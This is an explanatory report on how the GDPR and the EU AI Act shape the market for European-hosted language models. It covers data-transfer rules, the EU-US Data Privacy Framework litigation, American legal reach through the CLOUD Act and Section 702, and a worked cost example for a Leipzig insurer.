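# How the GDPR and the EU AI Act affect the business of European-hosted language models

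## What the two laws cover and what "European-hosted" means

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text, code or analysis. Training one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and few companies do it. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, is a separate business with many more companies. A European-hosted model runs on computers in the European Union, regardless of who owns the computers or made the model.

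Two EU laws shape the market for European-hosted language models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of information about people. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, governs AI systems and the models inside them. Neither law requires hosting in Europe, although some sellers present it as a requirement. European hosting can still be commercially valuable.

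### What the GDPR regulates

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers the "processing" of "personal data" and defines both terms broadly. Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, from a name, a number, a location or another trait. Processing is almost any operation on such data, including storing, consulting, sharing and erasing it. When a clerk pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot, both the clerk's employer and the company whose computers run the chatbot are processing personal data. The law does not cover purely private or household use.

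A company's duties under the GDPR depend on whether it is a controller, which determines why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Usually the employer is the controller and the company hosting the model is its processor. But a host that keeps customers' requests to train its own next model becomes a controller for that use, because it is using the data for its own purpose. According to CNIL, the French data protection authority, a company that fine-tunes a model (continues its training on the company's own data, to suit it to a particular job) becomes the controller for that stage.

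The GDPR applies to foreign companies that meet either of two tests. The first, establishment, covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an office or other stable presence in the EU. In its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2018), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers that a single employee can sometimes be enough, but a website that Europeans can merely open is not. In one of its examples, a Chinese online shop handles all its data in China but runs its European marketing from Berlin. The GDPR applies because the Berlin office helps make the shop profitable.

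The other test covers companies with no presence in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. The final guidelines changed little from that 2018 draft. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019) explains that this test requires intentional targeting, and that the law applies to a particular activity rather than to a whole company. An American model maker that sells subscriptions to people in Germany must follow the GDPR for those subscriptions, wherever its servers are.

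The establishment test also puts European companies at a disadvantage abroad. In another of the board's examples, a French firm offers a car-sharing app only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and the GDPR still applies to its data processing. A French host with customers in Brazil is in much the same position. An American competitor serving the same customers from Texas, with no European link to that business, doesn't have to follow the GDPR for them, though both companies must follow it when they serve customers in the EU.

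### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a component that becomes a system once someone adds the remaining parts, such as a user interface. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

The law sorts AI systems into four levels. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software for sorting job applicants' CVs and for credit scoring among the high-risk uses. These must meet detailed requirements, most of which the 2026 amendment (the AI omnibus) postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Chatbots must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems face no specific requirements, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats an estimate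 from the time of the original proposal that they would make up 85% of systems. The same language model can be used at several levels. Using it to sort a warehouse's stock notes brings no system-level duties, but using it to rank applicants for a job there brings heavy ones.

General-purpose AI models are those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They include the large language models of OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral. Since August 2025, their developers have had legal duties that apply however customers use the models. Developers of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones have additional duties.

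Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The amended Act, set out in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds providers that place models or systems on the EU market from any country, deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. White & Case (2024), in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, found this much broader than the GDPR's targeting test. The firm also noted that a recital (the explanatory text before the articles) refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself applies if the output is actually used there. Under the article's wording, a company could come under the law because a customer used its system's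 output in the EU.

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR, so a bank that uses a language model to process its customers' letters is a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act.

### Why neither law requires European hosting

The AI Act's definitions of provider, deployer and placing on the market do not mention where the computers are. A company may run a model in the United States and sell it in the EU if it meets the duties that come with selling there.

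Under the GDPR, location matters only indirectly. The establishment test applies "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not", but the law restricts transfers. The European Data Protection Board defines a transfer as a party that the GDPR binds for the processing in question sending personal data, or otherwise making it available, to another party in a country outside the European Economic Area. Transfers are lawful under certain conditions, for instance where the European Commission has decided that the other country protects data adequately. Salesforce's *GDPR Fiction versus Fact* lists the belief that European personal data must stay in Europe as a fiction. Salesforce, an American software company, has an interest in that answer, but the text of the regulation supports it.

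European hosting is commercially valuable because it can save customers the work of justifying a data transfer, provided that a European company runs the model in Europe and nobody outside Europe can access the data. If a company outside Europe can access the data, there may still be a transfer even when the server is in Frankfurt, because making data available counts as much as sending it.

Regulators give similar advice. For personal or sensitive data, CNIL generally favours running the model on the organisation's own premises. It accepts that cost will often make a remote host easier, in which case it asks for a contract that specifies who may see the data. If data may leave the EU because the infrastructure is outside it "or is operated by a non-European provider", the customer must also supervise the transfer. CNIL (2024) ranks a local system first, then a dedicated cloud server, then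 an API (a connection through which software sends requests to a supplier's model) or a consumer service. A company may depart from this guidance if it can defend the choice, but a cautious compliance officer has little reason to do so.

Business groups have complained about this effect. Commenting on regulators' transfer guidance, Allied for Startups and others feared that keeping data in Europe would become widespread and make European companies less competitive, according to a summary by the Cross-Border Data Forum. Cloud companies have responded to this caution by offering data residency, a promise to store data, and sometimes also process them, in a chosen region. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends keeping requests within one geography for "data residency regulations" and gives "GDPR in EU" as its example. The GDPR is not a data residency regulation, though the example probably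 reflects what customers ask for.

### Four meanings of "European"

Sales material conflates at least four separate facts: where the servers are, who controls the company that runs them, where the model was developed, and whether the customer could run the model alone, without any supplier's continuing permission.

For example, the French cloud company Scaleway (2025) announced in a press release that it was adding to a "catalog of sovereign models" running on "sovereign infrastructure in Europe". The infrastructure was in Europe and under European control, but the new models came from Alibaba in China and OpenAI in the United States. The models could be called "sovereign" only in the sense that anyone may download them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined similar products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It found that they give customers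 more domestic control over computing, data and local deployment, but often change the form of customers' dependence on the supplier rather than remove it.

| Case | Computers | Operator | Developer | Can the customer run it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model in an American cloud's Frankfurt data centre | European | American | American | No |
| French model sold through an American cloud | European if the customer picks a European region | American | European | Only if the weights are open and the customer downloads them |
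| Chinese open-weight model on a French company's servers | European | European | Chinese | Not on the shared service; yes after downloading it |
| Open-weight model in a European hospital's server room | European | European | Depends on the model | Yes |

Amazon is one of the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, along with Microsoft and Google. Its Bedrock service rents out models such as Claude, from the American company Anthropic. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock in Frankfurt, only the location is European, and that depends on a routing setting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes three ways of routing a request: inside a single region, across the regions of one geography such as the EU, or worldwide. It recommends worldwide routing for customers who want the most throughput at the best cost and have no data residency constraints. A customer who connects to Frankfurt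 and chooses this option may have its requests processed on another continent.

Mistral's *Cloud* page lists Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and the French cloud Outscale as places to buy its models. When Amazon added Mistral Large to Bedrock, it offered the model from Virginia, Oregon and Paris, so a French company could buy a French model and have it run in the United States. The arrangement became harder to classify in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure*, Azure customers will be able to use Mistral's own data centres in France. They would be running a French model in a French building through an American company's cloud service, and would need to find out which company's staff can access the data before calling the result European-controlled.

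**European hosts can run Chinese models.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Scaleway's *Generative APIs supported models* lists GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen, all Chinese models under permissive licences. Scaleway's *Generative APIs FAQ* places the shared service in a Paris data centre. The service is therefore located and controlled in Europe, and the Chinese developer receives no requests unless the host forwards them. The model still carries the effects of its training, including any slant in its answers.

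Customers of the shared service still depend on the host, however, because it chooses which models to keep. Scaleway set 1 August 2026 as the end date for Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, on its shared service, with requests then going to Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A customer who had picked Devstral for its French origin would have to notice the change and move.

**If the hospital runs a model in its own server room**, it is the operator, no outside host handles the patients' data, and the model keeps working if a supplier goes bankrupt or changes its terms. The model's origin can still vary, since the hospital could install a French, Chinese or American one. The hospital has fewer models to choose from, because it can run only those that fit its machines and whose makers release the weights, which excludes Claude. According to Scaleway's compatibility lists, Mistral Small 3.2 runs on a single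 Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres, while the far larger Mistral Large 3 needs a machine with eight.

All four cases depend on those foreign chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a University of Oxford study of who controls AI computing, which covered the region, the cloud company and the chip maker separately. A single chip maker supplies almost the whole market.

### Price, cost and reach

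Whether any of this pays depends on three quantities: the price buyers will pay, the seller's cost, and the share of the market open to the seller. In the simplest form,

profit = (share open to the seller × total demand) × (price − cost per unit) − fixed costs

This report usually measures demand in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Fixed costs include the legal and technical work that a law requires once, regardless of the number of customers.

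At Scaleway's example prices, Qwen3.5 costs €0.60 per million tokens read and €3.60 per million written. Three million words of patient letters are about four million tokens, so reading them costs €2.40, and writing summaries a tenth as long adds €1.44. A hospital running the same model alone would need a machine with eight H100s, and would pay for it even on days when it is little used. With so little text, the hospital would have to value independence highly to justify the expense.

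Qwen's weights are free to download, so any competitor can offer the identical model. Scaleway can therefore charge more than the cheapest competitor only for its Paris location, French ownership and reliability. An American cloud provider can also offer European hosting by opening a data centre in Frankfurt, but it cannot offer European control without changing its own ownership, so it cannot win buyers who require that control, however low its prices.

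## GDPR transfer rules and the reason to keep data in Europe

Suppose an insurer in Leipzig receives a letter from a customer, Anna Weber, who hurt her back in a car accident and wants the insurer to pay for physiotherapy. A claims handler pastes the letter into an office tool, which sends it to a language model for a summary. By the time the summary arrives, several companies may have handled Weber's name, address and medical details. If any of them is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the insurer probably has to justify a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. European hosting can save the insurer that work.

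### From Leipzig to the model and back

The insurer is the controller and the model's supplier is its processor, so Article 28 requires a contract between them before the handler sends anything. The contract must describe the data and the purpose. It must also bind the supplier to the insurer's documented instructions, including any on transfers, and provide for security, audits and the deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The insurer may use only a supplier that offers sufficient guarantees of complying with the GDPR, so it must also vet the supplier.

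The supplier will usually use other companies, called sub-processors, such as a cloud company that owns the computers. The insurer must authorise them. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the customer authorises a list of sub-processors in advance. OpenAI announces additions through a blog post, a notice in the service or, for customers who subscribe, an email, and customers then have 30 days to object. An insurer that doesn't subscribe could easily miss a new sub-processor in a country it has never assessed.

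If the supplier is an American company running the model in Virginia, the insurer makes a transfer as soon as the handler sends the prompt. If the insurer's contract is with the supplier's Irish subsidiary, which passes the prompt on to Virginia, the Irish company makes the transfer on the insurer's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers the insurer responsible in that case too (*Guidelines 05/2021*, 2023). Separate companies in one corporate group can count as separate parties, so sending the letter from a subsidiary to its parent can also be a transfer.

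Running the model in Frankfurt removes this transfer, but the letter may still leave Europe afterwards. Suppliers may keep prompts and answers for a while to investigate faults, and storing those logs with a cloud service outside the European Economic Area is a transfer. Suppliers may also scan requests for misuse. If a description of an injury sets off a filter for violent content and the supplier shows the letter to a reviewer at an American company, that is another transfer. If the insurer complains about garbled summaries and an engineer at a company in California opens the log, the EDPB counts displaying the letter on the engineer's screen as a transfer too.

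OpenAI's *Sub-processor list April 2025 update* (2025) named group companies in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Japan that provided technical and operational support for its API and business versions of ChatGPT. An insurer that wants to avoid all transfers therefore needs promises about logs, reviewers and support staff as well as where the model runs.

The summary's return to Leipzig is not a transfer, because the data are entering the European Economic Area. It is also not a transfer if the handler reads the summary on a laptop during a business trip to New York, because the handler is part of the insurer and a transfer needs two separate parties. If Weber had pasted the letter into an American chatbot herself, Chapter V would not apply, because no company would have sent it abroad. The chatbot's operator might still have to follow the rest of the GDPR.

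### The legal routes for a transfer

Chapter V of the GDPR ranks the grounds on which a company may send personal data abroad. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes the full text on its page *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*.

The simplest legal ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission decides whether a country, or certain sectors or organisations in it, protects personal data adequately. The EU's top court interprets this as protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The Commission must consider, among other things, how far the foreign government can access the data, whether people can go to court about it, and whether an independent authority enforces the rules. If the decision is positive, the insurer needs no further permission. The Commission must review the decision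 at least every four years and withdraw or change it, though not retroactively, if protection is no longer adequate.

Where no adequacy decision covers the recipient, the insurer must provide safeguards of its own. Usually these are standard contractual clauses, and using them involves several steps:

1. The insurer works out which data go to which companies, including any sub-processors that receive the data later.
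2. It signs the Commission's clauses with the recipient, in the version that fits their roles. No authority has to approve the contract.
3. It carries out a transfer impact assessment, which asks whether the law and practice of the destination country would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. For the United States, this includes the powers of the intelligence agencies.
4. If protection falls short, it adds supplementary measures, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.
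5. If protection still falls short, it must not make the transfer, or must stop it.

Encryption works well for a backup because the company storing it never has to read it. A language model usually needs Weber's letter in readable form to summarise it, so encryption protects the letter in transit and in storage but not while the model processes it. The insurer could replace her name and policy number with a code and keep the key in Leipzig, but a detailed account of the accident might still identify her.

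Corporate groups can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which a data protection authority has to approve. These rules mainly cover transfers within a group, so few insurers would write them just to use another company's model.

Article 49 lists exceptions for transfers covered by neither an adequacy decision nor safeguards, but none suits routine use of a model. Weber could give explicit consent after the insurer had explained the risks, but the insurer would need consent from every customer and another way to process the letters of those who refused. A transfer is also allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, as when a travel agency sends a guest's name to a hotel in New York. The insurer can pay for physiotherapy without an American model, so it would struggle to show that the transfer is necessary. A last exception covers a company's compelling interests,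 but only for non-repetitive transfers that concern a limited number of people, and the company must inform the authority. An insurer summarising hundreds of letters a day would clearly not qualify.

### Why two American arrangements fell

The United States has never had an adequacy decision for the whole country. Since 2000 the Commission has approved schemes that American companies can join. The first was Safe Harbour, which Privacy Shield replaced in 2016. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. His complaints led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, to strike down Safe Harbour in October 2015 (*Schrems I*) and Privacy Shield in July 2020 (*Schrems II*).

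According to the CJEU's own summary in *Protection des données* (2025), neither scheme guaranteed protection essentially equivalent to that of EU law. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) traces both rulings to government surveillance practices that did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Privacy Shield had tried to provide redress through an ombudsperson in the US State Department, but the court found that this official was not independent enough of the executive and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

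*Schrems II* also left standard contractual clauses valid but made the sender responsible for checking whether the recipient can honour them, which is why companies now write transfer impact assessments. This check matters for the insurer because a contract with an American supplier does not bind the American government.

The Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved on 10 July 2023, was the third attempt at a transfer arrangement with the United States. In October 2022, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14086, which put new limits on intelligence agencies, and the attorney general had issued rules for a new Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. American companies certify that they follow the framework's principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection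 agency, can act against those that don't. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026.

In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the privacy group that Schrems chairs, calls the framework largely a copy of the earlier deals. That is unfair to the framework's surveillance protections, whose review court has powers that the ombudsperson lacked. But the criticism has some merit, because the new protections rest on an executive order, which a later president can change.

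### Where the framework stands

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the CJEU, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies collected Europeans' data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. On independence, it relied on rules under which only the attorney general can remove the review court's judges, and only for good cause. On bulk collection, it held that *Schrems II* requires judicial review afterwards but not prior authorisation.

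The General Court judged the framework as it stood when the Commission adopted the adequacy decision, so its ruling doesn't settle whether American protection is adequate now. In *Schrems I*, by contrast, the CJEU said that a review of an adequacy decision must take later events into account.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the rules on dismissing the review court's judges and whether a body created by an executive act can count as a tribunal established by law. The other two challenge bulk collection without prior authorisation and the president's power to secretly add purposes for it. Latombe could also lose for a reason unrelated to American law. As EU Law Analysis (2025) explains, he brought the case directly rather than through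 a national judge, so he had to show that the decision affected him directly.

The outcome is hard to predict. The CJEU usually follows the non-binding opinion of its advocate general, but the privacy specialist Joe Jones, quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, says this does not hold for data transfers. He is right about *Schrems II*, where the court ruled on Privacy Shield although the advocate general had advised that it need not, but in *Schrems I* the court agreed with the advocate general. Jones also expects the judges to see themselves as guardians of data protection and to avoid dismissing the case on Latombe's standing.

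An American ruling has since weakened one of the framework's premises. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the president on 29 June 2026. The Court struck down the rule that a president may remove FTC commissioners only for cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent.

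The Commission's 2023 decision had described the FTC as independent and mentioned that rule. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), pointed this out in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to the responsible commissioner dated 31 July 2026. Talus asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework, but did not call for its repeal.

In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter to the Commission dated the day after the ruling, Schrems argued that EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection and that the US constitution now forbids it. He asked the Commission for an orderly repeal of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, with transition periods, and said he would go to court if it did nothing. He acknowledged that the framework stays in force until it is repealed or annulled. By 19 November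 2026 he had not filed a challenge.

Schrems also extended the argument to the surveillance side, writing that if Congress cannot create an independent executive body, a president's order cannot create one either. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, reject that conclusion. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court removed a limit that Congress had imposed on the president, while the attorney general's rules for the review court are limits that the executive has imposed on itself. Those limits can stand under the ruling, but a later attorney general could withdraw them. That weakness existed before *Slaughter* and seems to matter more for the surveillance side than the ruling does.

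US and EU officials have defended the framework. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports their remarks at a privacy conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect, because the FTC still has the power and the duty to act against companies that break their commitments. He added that few complaints reach the FTC, since the company, an independent dispute body and an arbitrator can all deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall, of the European Commission, said that the assessment was ongoing, that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side, and that it left the other transfer tools untouched.

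Greenstein's answer covers the FTC's powers, which nobody disputes, but the objection is about its independence, which the GDPR lists separately as a factor the Commission must consider. Klingvall's point about other tools is mostly right, but WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that companies using contractual clauses have generally assumed an independent FTC in their transfer impact assessments, so they may have to revise those too.

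The Commission could itself repeal the framework, but Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, think this unlikely because the Commission has repeatedly found US data protection adequate despite objections. They see at least a reasonable possibility that the CJEU will strike the framework down, and advise companies to plan as if it will. They did not expect the court challenges to end in 2026.

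### The insurer's four options

The Leipzig insurer has four cases to consider when choosing an endpoint (the address to which its software sends requests) and a legal ground.

| Option | Transfer paperwork | Main cost | Remaining transfer risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American endpoint under the framework | Check the supplier's certification; state the transfer in the privacy notice and internal records | Regular checks | A court or the Commission ends the framework |
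| American endpoint under contractual clauses | The same notice and records, plus signed clauses, an impact assessment and any supplementary measures | Legal work, again whenever American law changes | A regulator rejects the insurer's assessment |
| American endpoint after an annulment | Clauses for anyone who lacks them; a new assessment for everyone | Urgent legal work and perhaps a change of supplier | The new assessment fails and the transfers must stop |
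| European endpoint, with no access from outside | None under Chapter V, once the insurer has checked logs, sub-processors and support | Any extra charge for European hosting | The supplier changes its arrangements, or a foreign government demands data |

Using the framework takes little legal work because the Commission has already done the analysis. The insurer has to check that the company receiving the letter is itself certified, since a certified supplier may use a sub-processor that is not. Wilson Sonsini recommends adding contractual clauses as a second legal ground for the transfer, and Skadden's lawyers note that many companies already do so.

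If the insurer uses standard contractual clauses, it is formally responsible for the analysis. For now, it can rely heavily on the Commission's findings about the limits that the 2022 executive order put on US intelligence agencies, because those limits apply to Europeans' data whatever the legal ground for the transfer.

The effect of an annulment would depend largely on the court's reasons. If the judges objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the insurer could probably keep using the clauses with a revised assessment, because the supplier's duties would come from its contract and European authorities would still supervise the insurer. If they found the review court or bulk collection inadequate, the clauses would have the same defect, since the agencies could read the data whichever way the insurer sent it. The insurer would then need supplementary measures, but encryption, the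 best of these, does not work when the model has to read the letter. The insurer might have to move to a European endpoint within weeks and ask the old supplier to delete its logs. *Schrems II* took effect at once, and Schrems wants the Commission to act before any ruling, so that companies can avoid what noyb calls a "compliance cliff".

A European endpoint removes this problem if the supplier's other arrangements are also European. In an EDPB example, a Danish company uses the EU subsidiary of a foreign parent. The subsidiary processes the data only in the EU and nobody outside has access, so there is no transfer. Before signing, the Danish company must still consider whether the parent's government could order the subsidiary to hand over data, and whether the subsidiary would comply. If it complied, it would be making a transfer.

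Neither Wilson Sonsini nor Skadden estimates what the paperwork costs, but made-up figures can show how it affects what the insurer would pay for European hosting. Suppose the impact assessment costs €6,000 a year, an emergency change of supplier would cost €100,000, and the insurer puts the chance of needing one at 10% a year. Avoiding both is worth €6,000 + 0.10 × €100,000 = €16,000 a year. If the insurer sends 500,000 letters a year at 2,000 tokens each, summary included, it uses a billion tokens, so European hosting is worth up to €16 extra per million tokens. That is several times the price of many models. An insurer with fifty times as many letters and the same legal costs would pay at most 32 cents extra per million.

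In practice, moving would probably also cost the larger insurer more, which would raise its figure. Even so, transfer paperwork is mostly a fixed cost, while a surcharge on tokens grows with usage, so a European host's legal advantage should be easiest to sell to customers with sensitive data and modest volumes. That advantage would shrink if the CJEU upheld the framework. At a 2% yearly chance of an emergency move, the smaller insurer's figure would fall from €16 to €8.

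### The duties that remain

Sending Weber's letter to a European endpoint does not change the insurer's other duties under the GDPR. It still needs the Article 28 contract and has to check its supplier. It needs a legal ground for using the letter and, because the letter describes her health, must also meet the stricter conditions for medical data. It must tell customers what it does with their data, and it may well have to write a data protection impact assessment, which covers the risks of the processing itself and is separate from the transfer impact assessment. If Weber requests a copy of her data or its erasure, the insurer has to find out whether the supplier's logs still contain her letter. If it used the model to accept or reject claims without a human decision, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions would apply whether the model ran in Leipzig or Virginia.

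An American competitor's customers have all of these duties too, so a European location gives a host no legal advantage in meeting them. A European host can still compete by making the duties easier to meet, for instance by keeping no logs or offering a clearer contract, but an American company can do the same. If a host leaks a thousand claims letters, the insurer will normally have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, whether the leak happens in Paris or Virginia.

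## American legal reach over data stored in Europe

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run data centres in Frankfurt, so the Leipzig insurer can keep Anna Weber's letter in Germany and still use an American supplier. American authorities have little direct power over a data centre in Frankfurt, but they can give orders to its owner in the United States. Most of the concern is about two American laws. Criminal investigators use the CLOUD Act, and intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

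### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, investigators in an American drug case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force abroad, and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, under which a provider must preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

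The law covers companies under American jurisdiction that offer electronic communications or remote computing services to the public. Remote computing means storing or processing customers' data over a network, which seems to include running a language model on an insurer's letters. Storing the data with a German subsidiary does not necessarily put it beyond the law's reach. American courts generally consider a company to control any data it has the legal right or practical ability to obtain, and a parent can usually get documents from a subsidiary it owns outright.

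The CLOUD Act does not allow bulk collection. Investigators need a warrant from an American judge and must show reasonable grounds to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction (Richard, 2025, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a French Senate report on public cloud contracts).

The provider can object to an order, but this protects EU customers less than British ones. The law lets a provider ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU had none in mid-2025. For data in Frankfurt, the provider has to rely on comity, a principle under which judges weigh the interests of other countries. The court can also forbid the provider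 from telling the customer about the order.

### Section 702 and its uncertain future

Section 702 lets the intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. No judge approves individual targets. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves them for up to a year. The government can then direct providers to cooperate.

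| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Communications and remote computing companies under American jurisdiction | American communications and cloud companies |
| Who decides | A judge, case by case for the content of files | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under yearly court approval |
| Purpose | Evidence of a crime | Foreign intelligence |
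| How the provider can object | Ask a court to cancel the order | Challenge the directive before the surveillance court |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with no end date | Expired, but existing orders continue |

The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They select targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, so they would be unlikely to collect Weber's letter unless they had targeted her or somebody whose account handled it. Such targeting is unlikely for a claims department, but less so for an arms manufacturer or a foreign ministry.

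Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders remain in force until they expire. Providers must still obey them, and the surveillance court can hold those that refuse in contempt. The court reportedly gave its last yearly approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

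Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others demand reforms such as a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, it was unclear whether the annual defence bill would include an extension. The warrant requirement would apply when agencies search the collected data for Americans' communications, so it would not protect Weber.

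If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A customer who pays extra for a European-controlled host only because of Section 702 is therefore buying protection against a power that may disappear within months, although the CLOUD Act would remain.

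### What Article 48 blocks

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or authority's decision that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain how a European company should respond to such an order.

If an American prosecutor asks the insurer's host in Frankfurt directly for the letter, the host must inform the insurer without undue delay and should follow its instructions. If a mutual assistance treaty applies, the host should generally refer the prosecutor to the German authorities. It may not treat the request itself as permission to send the letter. Any disclosure needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and a ground for the transfer. A company can't easily use its own interest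 in avoiding American penalties as the legal basis, because the EDPB has found that people's rights outweighed that interest.

An American prosecutor can avoid Article 48 of the GDPR by sending the order to the parent company in the United States. The European Data Protection Board accepts that Article 48 does not cover this situation. But if a German subsidiary then passes the requested data to its parent, it makes a transfer and needs both a legal basis and a transfer ground. The board adds that an adequacy decision may supply the transfer ground, depending on its scope. The Data Privacy Framework could therefore conceivably help an American parent, though the subsidiary would still need a legal basis.

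If the subsidiary refuses to hand over the data, its parent risks contempt of court in the United States, but handing it over without a legal basis risks a GDPR fine of up to 4% of the group's worldwide turnover. The possible fine gives the parent a good argument when it asks an American judge to weigh European interests, though the judge may still order disclosure.

### Unlawful, or only riskier?

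The strict view is that no American-owned host can lawfully process personal data in Europe. A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a company arguably cannot offer these if a foreign court can compel it to break its contract. In July 2022 the public procurement chamber of the German state of Baden-Württemberg came close to this position when it excluded a bid to supply hospital software because the bidder used a Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud company. The servers were in Germany, but the chamber treated the mere possibility of access from outside Europe as an unlawful transfer.

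The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe overturned that decision two months later. It held that the hospitals could rely on the bidder's binding promise to process the data only in Germany and did not have to assume that the subsidiary would obey unlawful instructions from its parent.

French judges have also declined to ban American clouds. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the Health Data Hub, a state platform for medical research that ran on Microsoft's cloud. It accepted that an American order for the data could not be ruled out, but asked for stronger safeguards. In March 2021 it allowed Doctolib, a company that took bookings for Covid vaccinations, to keep using Amazon's cloud. The court gave weight to a procedure for contesting foreign orders, an encryption key held by a third party in France, and the deletion of data within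 three months. Both rulings came in urgent proceedings, so they didn't settle the legal question for good.

The EDPB's example of the Danish company, which may use a foreign-owned processor after weighing the risk, fits these rulings. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, a processor that hands data to a foreign government against its customer's instructions becomes a controller for that disclosure and has to answer for it. Mondaq, another legal site, reports that the board recommends contracts that let the processor depart from instructions only where EU or member state law requires it. A looser exception for anything "required by law" could also cover American orders.

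American ownership therefore makes a European host riskier, but under current rulings it does not make using the host unlawful. The insurer should record why it considers the risk acceptable, which will be harder to justify for medical files than for delivery notes. Choosing a host without American ties would save the insurer part of this work.

### What companies admit and what they report

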